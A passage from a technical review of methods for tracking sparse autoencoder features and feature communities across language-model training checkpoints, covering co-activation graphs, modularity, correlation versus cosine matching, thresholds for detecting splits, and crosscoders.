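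*Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity* (2021) tracked graphs of this kind in two image classifiers, saved after each of the first 30 passes through the data. In the deeper layers, images of the same category became more tightly linked as accuracy rose, while the shallow layers barely changed. But the researchers had fixed the communities in advance as the image categories, so communities could become more or less distinct, but no new ones could appear and none could split.

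### Features as nodes

If a concept is spread over many features, it may be better to make the features the nodes and look for groups of them. The usual starting point is a co-activation graph, which links features that tend to be active together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, weighted each link by pointwise mutual information:

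PMI(*i*, *j*) = log₂ [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))]

Here *P*(*i*) is the share of tokens on which feature *i* is active, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share on which both *i* and *j* are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens should be active together on 0.01% of them. If they are active together on 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 5.6. A feature active on every token has a PMI of zero with all others, so it can't dominate the graph as it would if links were weighted by raw counts.

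Most researchers then find the groups with the Louvain or the Leiden algorithm. In their standard form, both search for a division of the network with high modularity:

*Q* = Σ (*e* − *a*²)

The sum runs over all communities. For each one, *e* is the share of all links that lie inside it, and *a* is the share of all link ends that belong to its members, so *a*² is the share of links expected inside it by chance. If a network has two equal communities and 90% of its links lie inside them, *Q* is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 0.4. Louvain starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes into neighbouring communities as long as this raises *Q*. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. Leiden adds a step that prevents badly connected communities. Both put each node in exactly one community, which is a drawback when a feature contributes to several concepts.

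Kendiukhov applied Leiden to SAE features of two models that read gene activity in single cells instead of text. In the larger model, Geneformer, he found 141 groups across 18 layers. The six in the earliest layer corresponded to familiar biological themes such as the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism. These groups average more than 500 features each, so they are closer to subject areas than to single concepts. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) used a different clustering method and found similarly broad "lobes", one of which held features for code and mathematics.

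Kendiukhov's groups included at least 96% of the active features in every layer of Geneformer. This is weak evidence that most features belong to natural groups, because the algorithm puts every node somewhere. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features in two language models that co-occur more often than by chance. They found that most features were independent and only a small fraction formed clusters. Larger dictionaries also produced smaller clusters, so a researcher who used a larger dictionary at a later checkpoint could mistake this effect for groups breaking up.

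The communities found also depend on the text. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built a graph from a biology textbook, linking features of a Gemma model by the Jaccard overlap of the sentences in which they were active. They first discarded features for punctuation, formatting and general academic prose, partly by comparing the book with textbooks on history and geology. The remaining graph reproduced much of the book's division into chapters. This kind of filtering works when the researcher knows the subject in advance, but it would be riskier in a search for unexpected concepts because it could remove them.

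In a co-activation graph, a birth is the appearance of a group of features that had no counterpart at the previous checkpoint, though the individual features may already have existed. For example, a model could have separate features for instructions, grading and hypothetical scenarios long before they become active together on descriptions of an AI being tested. Tracking groups could detect this change as a birth, which tracking single features would miss. This is the main advantage of using features as nodes.

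A community splits when features that used to be active together separate into groups that are rarely active at the same time. One feature dividing into two does not necessarily split its community. For example, a general feature for tests might divide into one for school exams and one for software tests. If both are often active alongside the same features for questions and scores, they may stay in the same community, which then has one more feature.

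When each checkpoint has its own SAE, each also has its own nodes, which makes groups hard to compare across checkpoints. One solution is to match the features first and then compare the groups, but matching errors then look like changes in membership. If a group of ten features survives intact but the matching finds only seven of them, the two versions of the group share 7 of 13 distinct nodes, a Jaccard overlap of 0.54. *A model for generating temporal networks with dynamic community structure* (2026) uses a similarity measure for networks whose nodes join and leave between time steps. Such a measure helps with features that are really new or gone, but the remaining features still have to be matched across checkpoints.

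The other solution is to compare groups by the tokens they cover. This requires a rule for when a group covers a token. If one active member is enough, a single high-frequency feature will make its group cover nearly the whole sample. Requiring three active members would avoid this but add another arbitrary threshold.

Algorithms that look for dense groups can also easily miss real groups whose members are loosely linked. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families of features from astronomy and machine-learning abstracts, in which a general parent feature is active alongside each of its narrower children, but the children are rarely active together. A family with one parent and ten children has only 10 of the 55 possible links, so the researchers found families by searching outward from the parents.

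### Neurons as nodes

A neuron keeps its index throughout training, so neurons don't need to be matched between checkpoints. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) traces the co-activation graph of neurons to work by Horta and colleagues in 2021. The links in this graph are correlations between the neurons' activations over a set of inputs. A community would be born when the activations of previously unrelated neurons began to rise and fall together, and it would split when it separated into parts that varied independently.

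Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, built graphs of neurons at 20 stages in the training of small image classifiers. For each image category, they selected the 50 neurons with the highest average activation, linked those that were often highly active on the same images, and used the Louvain algorithm to group them into communities. In one layer of a network trained on small photographs, the largest community grew from 12 neurons to 39. Average community size rose with accuracy (correlation 0.80). In a network trained on handwritten digits with scrambled labels, the correlation was −0.27, which suggests that the growth depends on learning real patterns that link images to labels.

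However, Mostafa and Mondal compared only the sizes and overall quality of the communities and didn't follow any one community from stage to stage. They report that changes in the communities were hard to see in drawings of the graphs. Their rule for selecting neurons also meant that the graph's nodes could differ between stages.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a full-sized language model, OLMo 3 7B. Their nodes were the 4,096 coordinates of the activations that pass from layer to layer. They linked each coordinate to the 20 it correlated with most strongly over 1,000 text samples, and ran a version of Leiden that allows negative correlations. They did this for the untrained model, a checkpoint about a third of the way through pretraining, and the last pretraining checkpoint.

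Each layer had between 6 and 87 communities, even in the untrained model. The untrained model's communities captured more about how each layer transforms its input than random groups of the same sizes did. During training, coordinates with links to several communities came to have an unusually strong effect on the next layer. This pattern was absent from the untrained model but present in 14 of 32 layers at the middle checkpoint and 24 at the last. Fernando and Guitchounts advise researchers to compare any trained model with an untrained one. Without that comparison, a group of correlated coordinates is not evidence that the model has learned a concept.

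A fixed index can also hide a change of meaning. If a group of 50 neurons responds to legal text at one checkpoint and to French at the next, its Jaccard overlap between the two checkpoints is still 1, and the tracker will record no change. If a concept is a direction made up of small contributions from hundreds of neurons that also serve other concepts, those neurons may correlate too weakly to form a community. Larger units don't necessarily correspond to familiar concepts either. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) linked skills, and whole modules of three language models, through the skills the modules share. The communities of skills that Louvain found did not match established categories of cognitive function.

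Neuroscientists have the same problem with living neurons. *Stability of spontaneous, correlated activity in mouse auditory cortex* (2018) tracked communities of neurons across recording sessions by joining the sessions into one network, with adjustable ties between each neuron and its own copies. Stronger ties favour communities that stay the same across sessions, so how stable the brain appears depends partly on the strength the researcher chooses. *Optimizing state change detection in functional temporal networks through dynamic community detection* (2018) made these ties depend on how the neurons fired, which detected evolving communities better in simulations where groups of neurons changed their firing. The equivalent in a language model would be to compare each neuron's activations on the reference sample at different checkpoints, so this remedy for drifting neurons would also rely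 on the fixed tokens.

### Communities across the layers of GPT-2

The most complete attempt to follow features with community detection tracks them across the layers of a trained model rather than over the course of training. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, with an SAE of 24,576 features for each layer. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. Their measures included the correlation between two features' activations, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of tokens on which they fired, and the share of each set contained in the other. For the set-based measures, they counted a feature as active only at 20% or more of its maximum strength.

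They then discarded similarities below 0.1 and ran Louvain and Leiden on all the layers together, so that a community could extend from one layer to the next. Many communities were simple chains, such as one that followed a feature for panic and fear through the first six layers. Others branched. In one, a feature in layer 2 was active on the word "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific contexts, and a related feature in layer 4 was active mainly on evidence in court. But another community combined the names "allen" and "adams", so a tracker that treated each community as a concept would have given them a common history.

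Balcells and colleagues also counted events between layers. A feature passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95, disappeared if it had no such successor, and appeared if it had no such predecessor. They chose 0.95 by adjusting the threshold until they judged that pairs of features near it had equivalent descriptions. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. Some of these features may have split or merged, since a narrower successor would rarely reach a correlation of 0.95. The researchers looked for traces of the missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE did not reconstruct, and found none.

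These rates don't measure how fast features change during training. Successive layers process the same token in one pass, and each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so much of the content carries over directly. A checkpoint does not receive activations from an earlier checkpoint.

One could still adapt the method by replacing layers with checkpoints, but it would need a lot of text. With 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the feature pairs between two of GPT-2's middle layers were active together ten times or fewer. With 10 million tokens, the figure was still 86%. A reference sample of 20,000 tokens, like the one Stecher and colleagues use, may be enough to describe the firing set of a common feature, but far too small to measure which rare features belong together.

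### The missing direct test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a dynamic community algorithm on a language model's features across training checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues come closest. They compare features on a fixed sample of tokens at seven checkpoints and use containment to arrange the features in a hierarchy. But they match each feature to at most one successor, so if a firing set split in two, at least one part would count as a birth. Their hierarchy also collects every feature that a chain of containment links can reach, rather than dividing the features into communities. In the smaller of their two models, chains starting from 51 features reached 64% of all active features by the end of training.

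Fernando and Guitchounts detected communities at several checkpoints, but their nodes were coordinates rather than features, and they compared communities across layers, not across checkpoints.

Firing sets are the most promising option to test directly, because both alternatives need the fixed tokens to establish what has stayed the same. Overlapping sets would rule out trackers that put each node in only one community, but a researcher could apply the matching rule of Greene, Doyle and Cunningham unchanged, because it needs only lists of members. For concepts spread over several features, the researcher could track the tokens on which several members of a group are active. The researcher would also need to test the tracker on data with planted events, such as splits and merges. *A model for generating temporal networks with dynamic community structure* provides synthetic networks with known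 splits and merges, but it imitates networks such as emails and citations. A closer test would plant events in the firing sets themselves, for instance by dividing some sets at a known checkpoint, and count how many the tracker finds.

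## Matching features between checkpoints, and the threshold for a match

The most direct way to follow features through training is to train a separate SAE on every checkpoint, then match features between checkpoints. This requires choosing a similarity measure, a rule for pairing features and a match threshold. A poor choice of any of these can make a feature that persists look as if it disappeared and a new one appeared.

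### Two measures of similarity

One can compare two features by the tokens that activate them. The usual measure is the correlation of their activation profiles over the reference sample:

*r*(*u*, *v*) = Σ (*aᵤ* − *āᵤ*)(*aᵥ* − *āᵥ*) / √[Σ (*aᵤ* − *āᵤ*)² · Σ (*aᵥ* − *āᵥ*)²]

The sums run over all tokens in the sample. Here *aᵤ* is the strength of feature *u* on a token, and *āᵤ* is its average strength over the sample. The correlation is 1 if the two profiles rise and fall exactly in step and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the profiles 5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 4, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, it is 0.95. Doubling all of a feature's strengths doesn't change the correlation, which helps because separately trained SAEs may use different scales.

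The correlation between two features must include tokens that activate only one of them. *SharedSAE* (2026), a study of one dictionary for several language models, keeps these tokens because they are genuine disagreements between the features. Without them, a feature active on all kinds of tests could correlate perfectly with one active only on school exams. Correlation also corrects for chance overlap, which Jaccard overlap does not. Two unrelated features that are each active on 90% of tokens have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.82 but an expected correlation of 0.

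The other measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *dᵤ* · *dᵥ* / (‖*dᵤ*‖ ‖*dᵥ*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Calculating it requires only the weights of the two SAEs and no text, so it takes little compute. Researchers often count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match, as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) do.

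The two measures can disagree because, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, an SAE's decoder sets a feature's direction, while the encoder and the selection rule determine when the feature is active. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can have exactly the right direction and almost never be among the *K* strongest. Its cosine with the corresponding feature in another dictionary would then be near 1 and the correlation of their profiles near 0. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) includes a stricter test, in which a feature must have the same partner whether it is matched by encoder weights or by decoder directions, and both similarities must be above 0.7.

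The opposite disagreement arises when the model's internal coordinates change. Suppose training swapped two coordinates of the activation space and adjusted the later layers to compensate. The model would produce the same output, and a feature for legal text would be active on the same tokens. But if the feature's direction had been (1, 0), it would now be (0, 1), and the cosine between the two would be 0. Real training can also move directions, though less neatly. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that decoder directions are unreliable for matching when two SAEs reconstruct very different activations. They were comparing layers, but checkpoints from early and late in training may differ as much.

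Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how often cosine misses a strong relation between features in neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M. They removed one feature from the update that a layer adds to the activations, and checked whether a feature of the resulting activations changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of the 38,125 such effects they found, the affected feature had a cosine below 0.7 both with the removed feature and with the earlier feature that had been active alongside it. In a partial check on a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 54%. These results show that a low cosine is poor evidence that two features are unrelated. They don't measure how many true matches cosine would miss between checkpoints, because a feature that helps to activate another need not represent the same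 concept.

### Profiles settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models and compared their profiles and directions at each checkpoint with those at the final step, 143,000. By step 1,000, the profiles already correlated strongly with the final ones, but the directions were close to random relative to the final directions and kept moving towards them for the rest of training. The researchers analysed no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so they can't say when in that interval the profiles settled.

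Part of this contrast follows from how the features were chosen. A feature counted as long-lived only if its profile kept correlating at 0.5 or more across most checkpoints, which excluded features with unstable profiles. There was no such requirement for directions. Chance differences between separately trained SAEs would also lower the cosines, but would not by themselves bring the directions steadily closer to their final positions.

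The model's predictions depend on the features' directions. When the researchers replaced each of these features' final directions with its direction from step 1,000 and changed nothing else, the prediction loss of Pythia-160M rose by 0.96. Removing the features raised it by 0.90. In the 410-million-parameter model, the figures were 0.61 and 0.52. Using the early directions was therefore no better than removing the features, even though the features' profiles had been recognisable since step 1,000.

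A tracker that matched features by direction would probably record many deaths and births early in training, often for features that were active on much the same text throughout. Matching by activation profile avoids this, but a stable profile doesn't show that the model was already using the feature as it does at the end of training.

### Pairing the features

Stecher and colleagues accordingly match by profile. Their procedure has six steps:

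1. Train an SAE on each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints, which makes 28 dictionaries per model.
2. Run every checkpoint over the same 20,000 tokens and keep the features that are active on at least 0.5% of them.
3. Compute the correlation between every old and every new feature for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints in the same layer.
4. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
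5. Accept a pair as a match if its correlation is at least 0.5. Count an old feature without a match as dead and a new one without a match as born.
6. Join the accepted matches into lineages.

The fourth step uses Hungarian assignment, an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest total correlation without trying every possibility. This pairing may not give each feature its closest partner. Suppose old feature A correlates at 0.9 with new feature X and 0.8 with Y, while old feature B correlates at 0.7 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.5, so the algorithm chooses that pairing and both old features continue. A tracker that accepted the closest pair first would have recorded the death of B and the birth of Y.

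The algorithm pairs features even when no suitable match exists, so a pairing is not evidence of a match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that pairings based on encoders and on decoders can agree even when the paired features are only moderately similar. The fifth step therefore needs a threshold.

However, applying the threshold after pairing can discard good matches. Suppose A correlates at 0.6 with X and 0.45 with Y, while B correlates at 0.45 with X and 0.1 with Y. The highest total, 0.9, comes from pairing A with Y and B with X. Both pairs then fail the threshold of 0.5, and the tracker records two deaths and two births, although A and X were similar enough to match. Setting every correlation below the threshold to zero before running the algorithm prevents this.

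The minimum activity in the second step creates another false event. A feature active on 160 of the 20,000 tokens passes the minimum of 100. If it splits into two features active on 80 tokens each, both fall below the minimum, and the tracker records a death with no births.

Lineages can also drift, as communities of people do, until their first and last features have no tokens in common. Suppose a feature is always active on 100 tokens but replaces 40 of them between one checkpoint and the next. Profiles from consecutive checkpoints then correlate at about 0.6, and the tracker accepts every match. If the feature loses original tokens each time, 60 of them remain after one step, 20 after two and none after three. Comparing each profile with the final one, as Stecher and colleagues did for their long-lived features, reveals this drift.

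### A stricter threshold

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, required a correlation above 0.8 for a match. They trained a one-layer language model on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on simple stories. They merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. They gave each of the four models its own dictionary of 16,384 features and compared profiles over 3 million tokens.

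One study counted a feature as persisting if some feature in the later model correlated with it above 0.8, and as disappearing if none did. A feature in the later model with no such predecessor counted as emerging. Only 959 features of the original model, about 6% of its dictionary, persisted into either fine-tuned copy. In the merged model, 1,210 features had a predecessor in one of the copies. Of these, 481 went back to the original model, and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning.

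Horn and Elliott chose a threshold of 0.8 after several rounds of inspecting pairs by hand, and judged pairs above it similar enough to count as the same feature. This supports the matches they accepted, but it doesn't show that the other 94% of the original features had disappeared. A threshold of 0.5 would have counted at least as many features as persisting. The dictionaries were also trained on different mixtures of text, which can change their features even where the models agree.

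In their main example of a disappearing feature, the original model had a feature for the part of Python code that handles errors. Its closest match in the Lua model correlated with it at only 0.41, so they recorded the feature as having disappeared. But the Lua feature still responded to error handling, and it was seven times more active on other tokens. The original feature may have become part of a broader one. If so, "merged" or "broadened" would be a better description than "disappeared". A short calculation can show that the correlation is consistent with this reading.

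### What the threshold does to a split

To see how a threshold applies to a split, suppose every feature is either off (strength 0) or on (strength 1). A parent feature is active on a share *p* of all tokens. It splits, and one child takes over a share *s* of those tokens. The child is then active on a share *sp* of all tokens, and only on tokens where the parent was active.

The average product of the two strengths is therefore *sp*, while the product of their averages is *p* × *sp*. The difference, *sp*(1 − *p*), is the covariance. The variances are *p*(1 − *p*) for the parent and *sp*(1 − *sp*) for the child. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

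*r* = *sp*(1 − *p*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*) · *sp*(1 − *sp*)] = √*s* · √[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *sp*)]

For a rare parent, the second square root is nearly 1, so the correlation is close to √*s*. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts children that fire on at least about a quarter of the parent's tokens, and a threshold of 0.8 requires about 64%. The same formula applies in reverse when an old feature becomes part of a broader one. The error-handling feature's correlation of 0.41 is consistent with its firing set making up about a sixth of the Lua feature's.

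The table shows how a tracker would record various splits of a rare feature. In the last column, any number of children may match the parent.

| Shares of the parent's tokens | Correlations with the parent | One-to-one, threshold 0.5 | One-to-one, threshold 0.8 | Several children allowed, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5% | 0.97, 0.22 | continuation and birth | continuation and birth | continuation and birth |
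| 70%, 30% | 0.84, 0.55 | continuation and birth | continuation and birth | split |
| 60%, 40% | 0.77, 0.63 | continuation and birth | death and two births | split |
| 50%, 50% | 0.71, 0.71 | continuation and birth | death and two births | split |
| four times 25% | just under 0.50 each | death and four births | death and four births | death and four births |

An even split thus counts as one continuation and one birth at a threshold of 0.5, but as one death and two births at 0.8. A researcher comparing birth counts from studies with different thresholds could mistake the effect of the threshold for a difference between the models.

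The formula also limits how high a threshold can be and still detect splits. If the children have no tokens in common, their shares add up to at most 1, so they can't both correlate with the parent above √½, or about 0.71. Horn and Elliott did not require one-to-one matches, but with a threshold of 0.8 they still could not have found such a split. Directions have a similar limit. If the parent's direction is an even mixture of two perpendicular directions, its cosine with each is 0.707, barely above the usual threshold of 0.7.

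The second square root matters for common features. If a parent active on 90% of tokens splits evenly into two, each child correlates with it at only 0.30, so the split would count as a death and two births even with a threshold of 0.5.

Real features also vary in activation strength, so the correlation depends more on which tokens a child takes than on how many. If a child of a rare feature keeps the parent's strengths on the tokens it takes, the correlation is roughly the square root of its share of the parent's total squared strength. Suppose the parent has strength 5 on 20 tokens and strength 1 on 80 others. The squared strengths total 500 for the strong tokens and 80 for the weak ones. A child that takes only the 20 strong tokens correlates with the parent at 0.93, and a child that takes the 80 weak ones at 0.37. At either threshold, the tracker would treat the child with a fifth of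 the tokens as the continuation and the child with four fifths as newly born. This may be right if the strong activations express the concept best, but comparing firing sets would have reversed the result.

The threshold also limits how much the set of tokens a feature fires on can change between checkpoints. If a rare on/off feature fires on the same number of tokens at both checkpoints, the correlation is about equal to the share of tokens that stay the same. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows up to half of the tokens to change, and 0.8 allows up to a fifth. Lowering the threshold catches more splits but also matches features that have less in common.

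### Why one-to-one matching cannot record a split

A split requires one old feature to have at least two successors. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that Hungarian assignment matches each feature with at most one feature in the other dictionary, so the method cannot record a split at any threshold. If the threshold is high, the second successor has no match and counts as newly born. If the threshold is very low, the algorithm may match the second successor with an unrelated old feature that has no better partner, and the successor then counts as that feature's continuation.

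This matters for dating a concept. Suppose a model has a general feature for tests from early in training, which later splits into one for school exams and one for tests of AI systems. If the exam feature activates on more of the original feature's tokens, a one-to-one tracker will probably treat it as the continuation and record the AI-testing feature as a birth with no ancestor. The recorded date would be right for the AI-testing feature, but the record would omit that it split from the general one.

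One alternative is many-to-one matching, which pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart in the other dictionary, even if another feature already has the same counterpart. Searching from old features to new ones can reveal merges, because several old features may match the same new one, but it cannot reveal splits, because each old feature gets only one match. Finding splits requires searching from new features to old ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that reversing the roles of two models changed the results of many-to-one matching, so a tracker should search in both directions.

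Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether the choice of matching rule matters when comparing dictionaries of the same model. They trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds and matched features using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Many-to-one and Hungarian matching found matches for nearly the same set of features, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.978. This suggests that the choice of rule matters little when studying how reproducible features are, but it is weaker evidence for tracking, because the model had not changed between dictionaries and so had not split any concepts.

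### Containment and combinations of features

Containment can detect splits that correlation misses, because it doesn't fall when a child is small. In a 95/5 split, both children have a containment of 1.0 in the old parent, although the smaller one correlates with it at only 0.22. Stecher and colleagues use containment to link features at the same checkpoint, but it could also be applied between checkpoints. To guard against chance overlap with broad features, they also require two features to be active together more than twice as often as expected, by their measure. A split tracker should also check that the children together cover most of the parent. Otherwise, a small new feature inside an old one would count as evidence of a split even if the old feature continued unchanged.

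Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, uses a more flexible method, called sparse maps. Instead of looking for one partner, it writes each decoder direction in dictionary A as a sum of a few directions from dictionary B, with weights that can't be negative:

*D*_A ≈ *D*_B *M*

The columns of *D*_A and *D*_B are the decoder directions of the two dictionaries, and each column of *M* lists the weights for one feature of A. A feature that continues into B would need only one nonzero weight. If an old direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the new dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), *M* gives them the weights 0.6 and 0.8, which reproduces the old direction exactly. Cosine matching with a threshold of 0.7 would match the old direction only to (0, 1).

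To find the weights, the algorithm starts with the direction in B that best fits the original direction. It then adds the direction that best fits what is left over, recalculates all the weights, and repeats until the sum has a cosine of about 0.9 with the original direction or it has used 32 directions.

Li tested the maps on SAEs trained with different seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. An attribution graph lists the predicted effect of every feature in one layer on every feature in the next, and Li measured how well each method translated this graph from one pair of dictionaries to another. One-to-one matching scored 0.22 and sparse maps scored 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Nearly all of the gain came from combining features. Letting several features choose the same partner raised the score only to about 0.25, while combinations of up to four directions reached 0.40 and those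 of up to eight reached 0.46.

These results also show why the maps would be hard to use to detect splits. Only 20% of the decoder directions could be reproduced with a single direction from the other dictionary. Another 51% needed a combination, and the other 29% did not reach the required accuracy even with 32 directions. All the dictionaries described the same model, so none of these combinations reflected a change during training. If an old feature corresponded to a combination of five features at the next checkpoint, that alone would not be evidence of a split. The number of directions needed also depends on the required accuracy, because a direction that is exactly the sum of two others may also be close enough to a third direction to be matched by that one alone.

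Another drawback of decoder directions is that they keep changing during training. One could avoid this by fitting activation profiles instead, writing each old profile as a weighted sum of new ones. In a clean split, the parent's profile would be the sum of its children's profiles, however much their directions had changed. This method is untested between checkpoints, and its result would depend on the reference sample.

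### How the reference sample changes matches

The same two features can match or fail to match depending on the reference sample. Suppose a feature is active on every passage about tests at one checkpoint, and only on passages about software tests at the next. If the sample has 90 tokens from school exams and 10 from software tests, the later feature is active on a tenth of the tokens that activated the earlier one. The correlation is about 0.32, so the tracker records a death and a birth. If the proportions are reversed, the correlation is about 0.95, and the tracker records a continuation.

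Such sensitivity may have little effect on averages over many features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* matched the features of two Pythia models on 40,000 tokens from RedPajama, a general collection of text, and again on 40,000 from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The overall similarity scores were close, and slightly higher in most cases with OpenWebText. But both collections are broad, and similar averages don't show that each feature had the same match both times, because a specialised feature could change matches without visibly changing the overall score.

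A sample can also lack the text needed to distinguish two features. If it has no passages about tests of AI systems, a feature for all tests and a feature for all tests except those of AI systems will have identical profiles. A feature that is active only on the missing text will have a profile of zeros, and its correlation with any other feature is undefined because the calculation divides by zero. Horn and Elliott could observe the change in the error-handling feature only because their sample contained Python error handling, which a sample of only Lua code would have lacked.

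When the sample is small, matches of rare features depend partly on chance. Suppose a feature splits evenly in two, so that each child would correlate with it at 0.71 given unlimited text. If the sample contains only 10 of the parent's tokens, the minimum *SharedSAE* requires for this kind of comparison, there is a 34% chance that one child will be active on at least seven of them. Its correlation with the parent would then be at least 0.84, enough to count as a continuation at a threshold of 0.8. With 100 of the parent's tokens, the chance of passing that threshold is below 1%. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would have about 300 active tokens in a sample the size of Horn and Elliott's, but only two in a sample the size of Stecher and colleagues'.

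Cao and colleagues propose a method that depends less on exact tokens. They describe each feature by the passages that activate it most, represented as points in a common activation space and weighted by the feature's strength. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other. Two features can therefore be close even if their firing sets don't overlap, provided the passages are about the same subject. This could help with rare features, but it might hide a split. If passages about school exams and software tests lie near each other in the common space, both child features will look much like the parent and like each other.

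If a researcher adds passages about a concept such as being tested, the correlations will depend on how many are added. Reporting the correlation separately for ordinary text and for the added passages would show this effect. A researcher can also redraw the sample's tokens at random many times and see which matches still appear. Stecher and colleagues do this for their containment links and keep only those that appear in at least 80% of 30 redrawn samples. Applied to matches, this check would identify births that depend on a handful of tokens, but not those that depend on a kind of text missing from the sample.

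## Keeping one feature index throughout training

Some researchers avoid matching features between checkpoints by building dictionaries in which feature 512 at one checkpoint is also feature 512 at the next. They either start each dictionary from the weights of the previous one or fit a single dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Both methods produce an unbroken record for every index, but one index doesn't always stand for one concept.

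### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

SAE-Track, a method from Xu and colleagues, begins by training an ordinary SAE on the first checkpoint. The SAE for each later checkpoint starts from the trained weights of the previous one instead of random weights. If the model has changed little between checkpoints, each feature needs only a small adjustment and will probably keep its meaning.

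The argument that the model does change little rests on a bound for a single training step. In plain gradient descent, a step moves the model's weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the gradient's length is at most *G*, the weights move by at most η*G*. If activations change by at most *L* times the distance the weights move, then

‖*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)‖ ≤ η*LG*

A learning rate below ε/(*LG*) therefore keeps the change in any activation below ε in a single step. But an example on Pythia-410M used only every fifth checkpoint from step 23,000 on, so the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. Over that many steps, the bound is 5,000 times as large. It motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that features keep their meanings.

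This method saves a lot of compute. In the same example, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The whole series of nearly 60 SAEs took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if each had been trained from scratch. The last SAE had similar reconstruction quality and sparsity to one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint.

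Inherited weights could distort the history, however. Xu and colleagues found that features gradually settle into their final meanings and directions, but early dictionaries might have used up the available features and left little room for complex ones that formed later. To test this, they ran the procedure backwards, fine-tuning from the final checkpoint towards the first. The overall pattern was the same, so the order of training is unlikely to have produced it. But the backward dictionaries also inherit their neighbours' weights, so both series could make features look more stable than they are. The similar overall trends also don't show that any particular index had the same history in both series.

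### One dictionary for all checkpoints

The other approach is the crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024 to compare layers and models. Ge and colleagues adapted it to training checkpoints in work presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. They ran each token of text through all the checkpoints, which gives one activation *xₜ* for every checkpoint *t*. The encoder combines them into a single strength for each feature:

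*fᵢ* = σ(Σₜ *wᵢₜ* · *xₜ* + *bᵢ*)

The function σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights *wᵢₜ*, but the strength *fᵢ* is common to all of them. The decoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation separately:

*x̂ₜ* = *cₜ* + *f₁d₁ₜ* + *f₂d₂ₜ* + …

Here *dᵢₜ* is the decoder direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. Its length, the decoder norm, can differ between checkpoints. Training minimises

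loss = Σₜ ‖*xₜ* − *x̂ₜ*‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(*fᵢ*‖*dᵢₜ*‖)

where Ω grows with the size of a feature's contribution to the reconstruction.

Minimizing the loss pushes a feature's decoder norm toward zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on a legal text, and the activation at an early checkpoint contains nothing that corresponds to it. A decoder norm of 0.2 would add a contribution of length 1, which would raise the squared error by 1 and also incur a penalty. A norm of zero avoids both. At a later checkpoint where the activation contains a legal component of length 5, a norm of 1 reproduces it, while a norm of zero would leave a squared error of 25. Ge and colleagues therefore interpret a norm near zero as absence and a rising norm as the formation of a feature.

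Crosscoders were fitted to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens and 32 checkpoints. At each checkpoint of the smaller model, the crosscoder was about as accurate and sparse as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, so sharing one index did little harm to reconstruction. However, it takes a lot of memory. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features and about 4.8 billion encoder and decoder weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself. Memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

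### Does a small norm mean absence?

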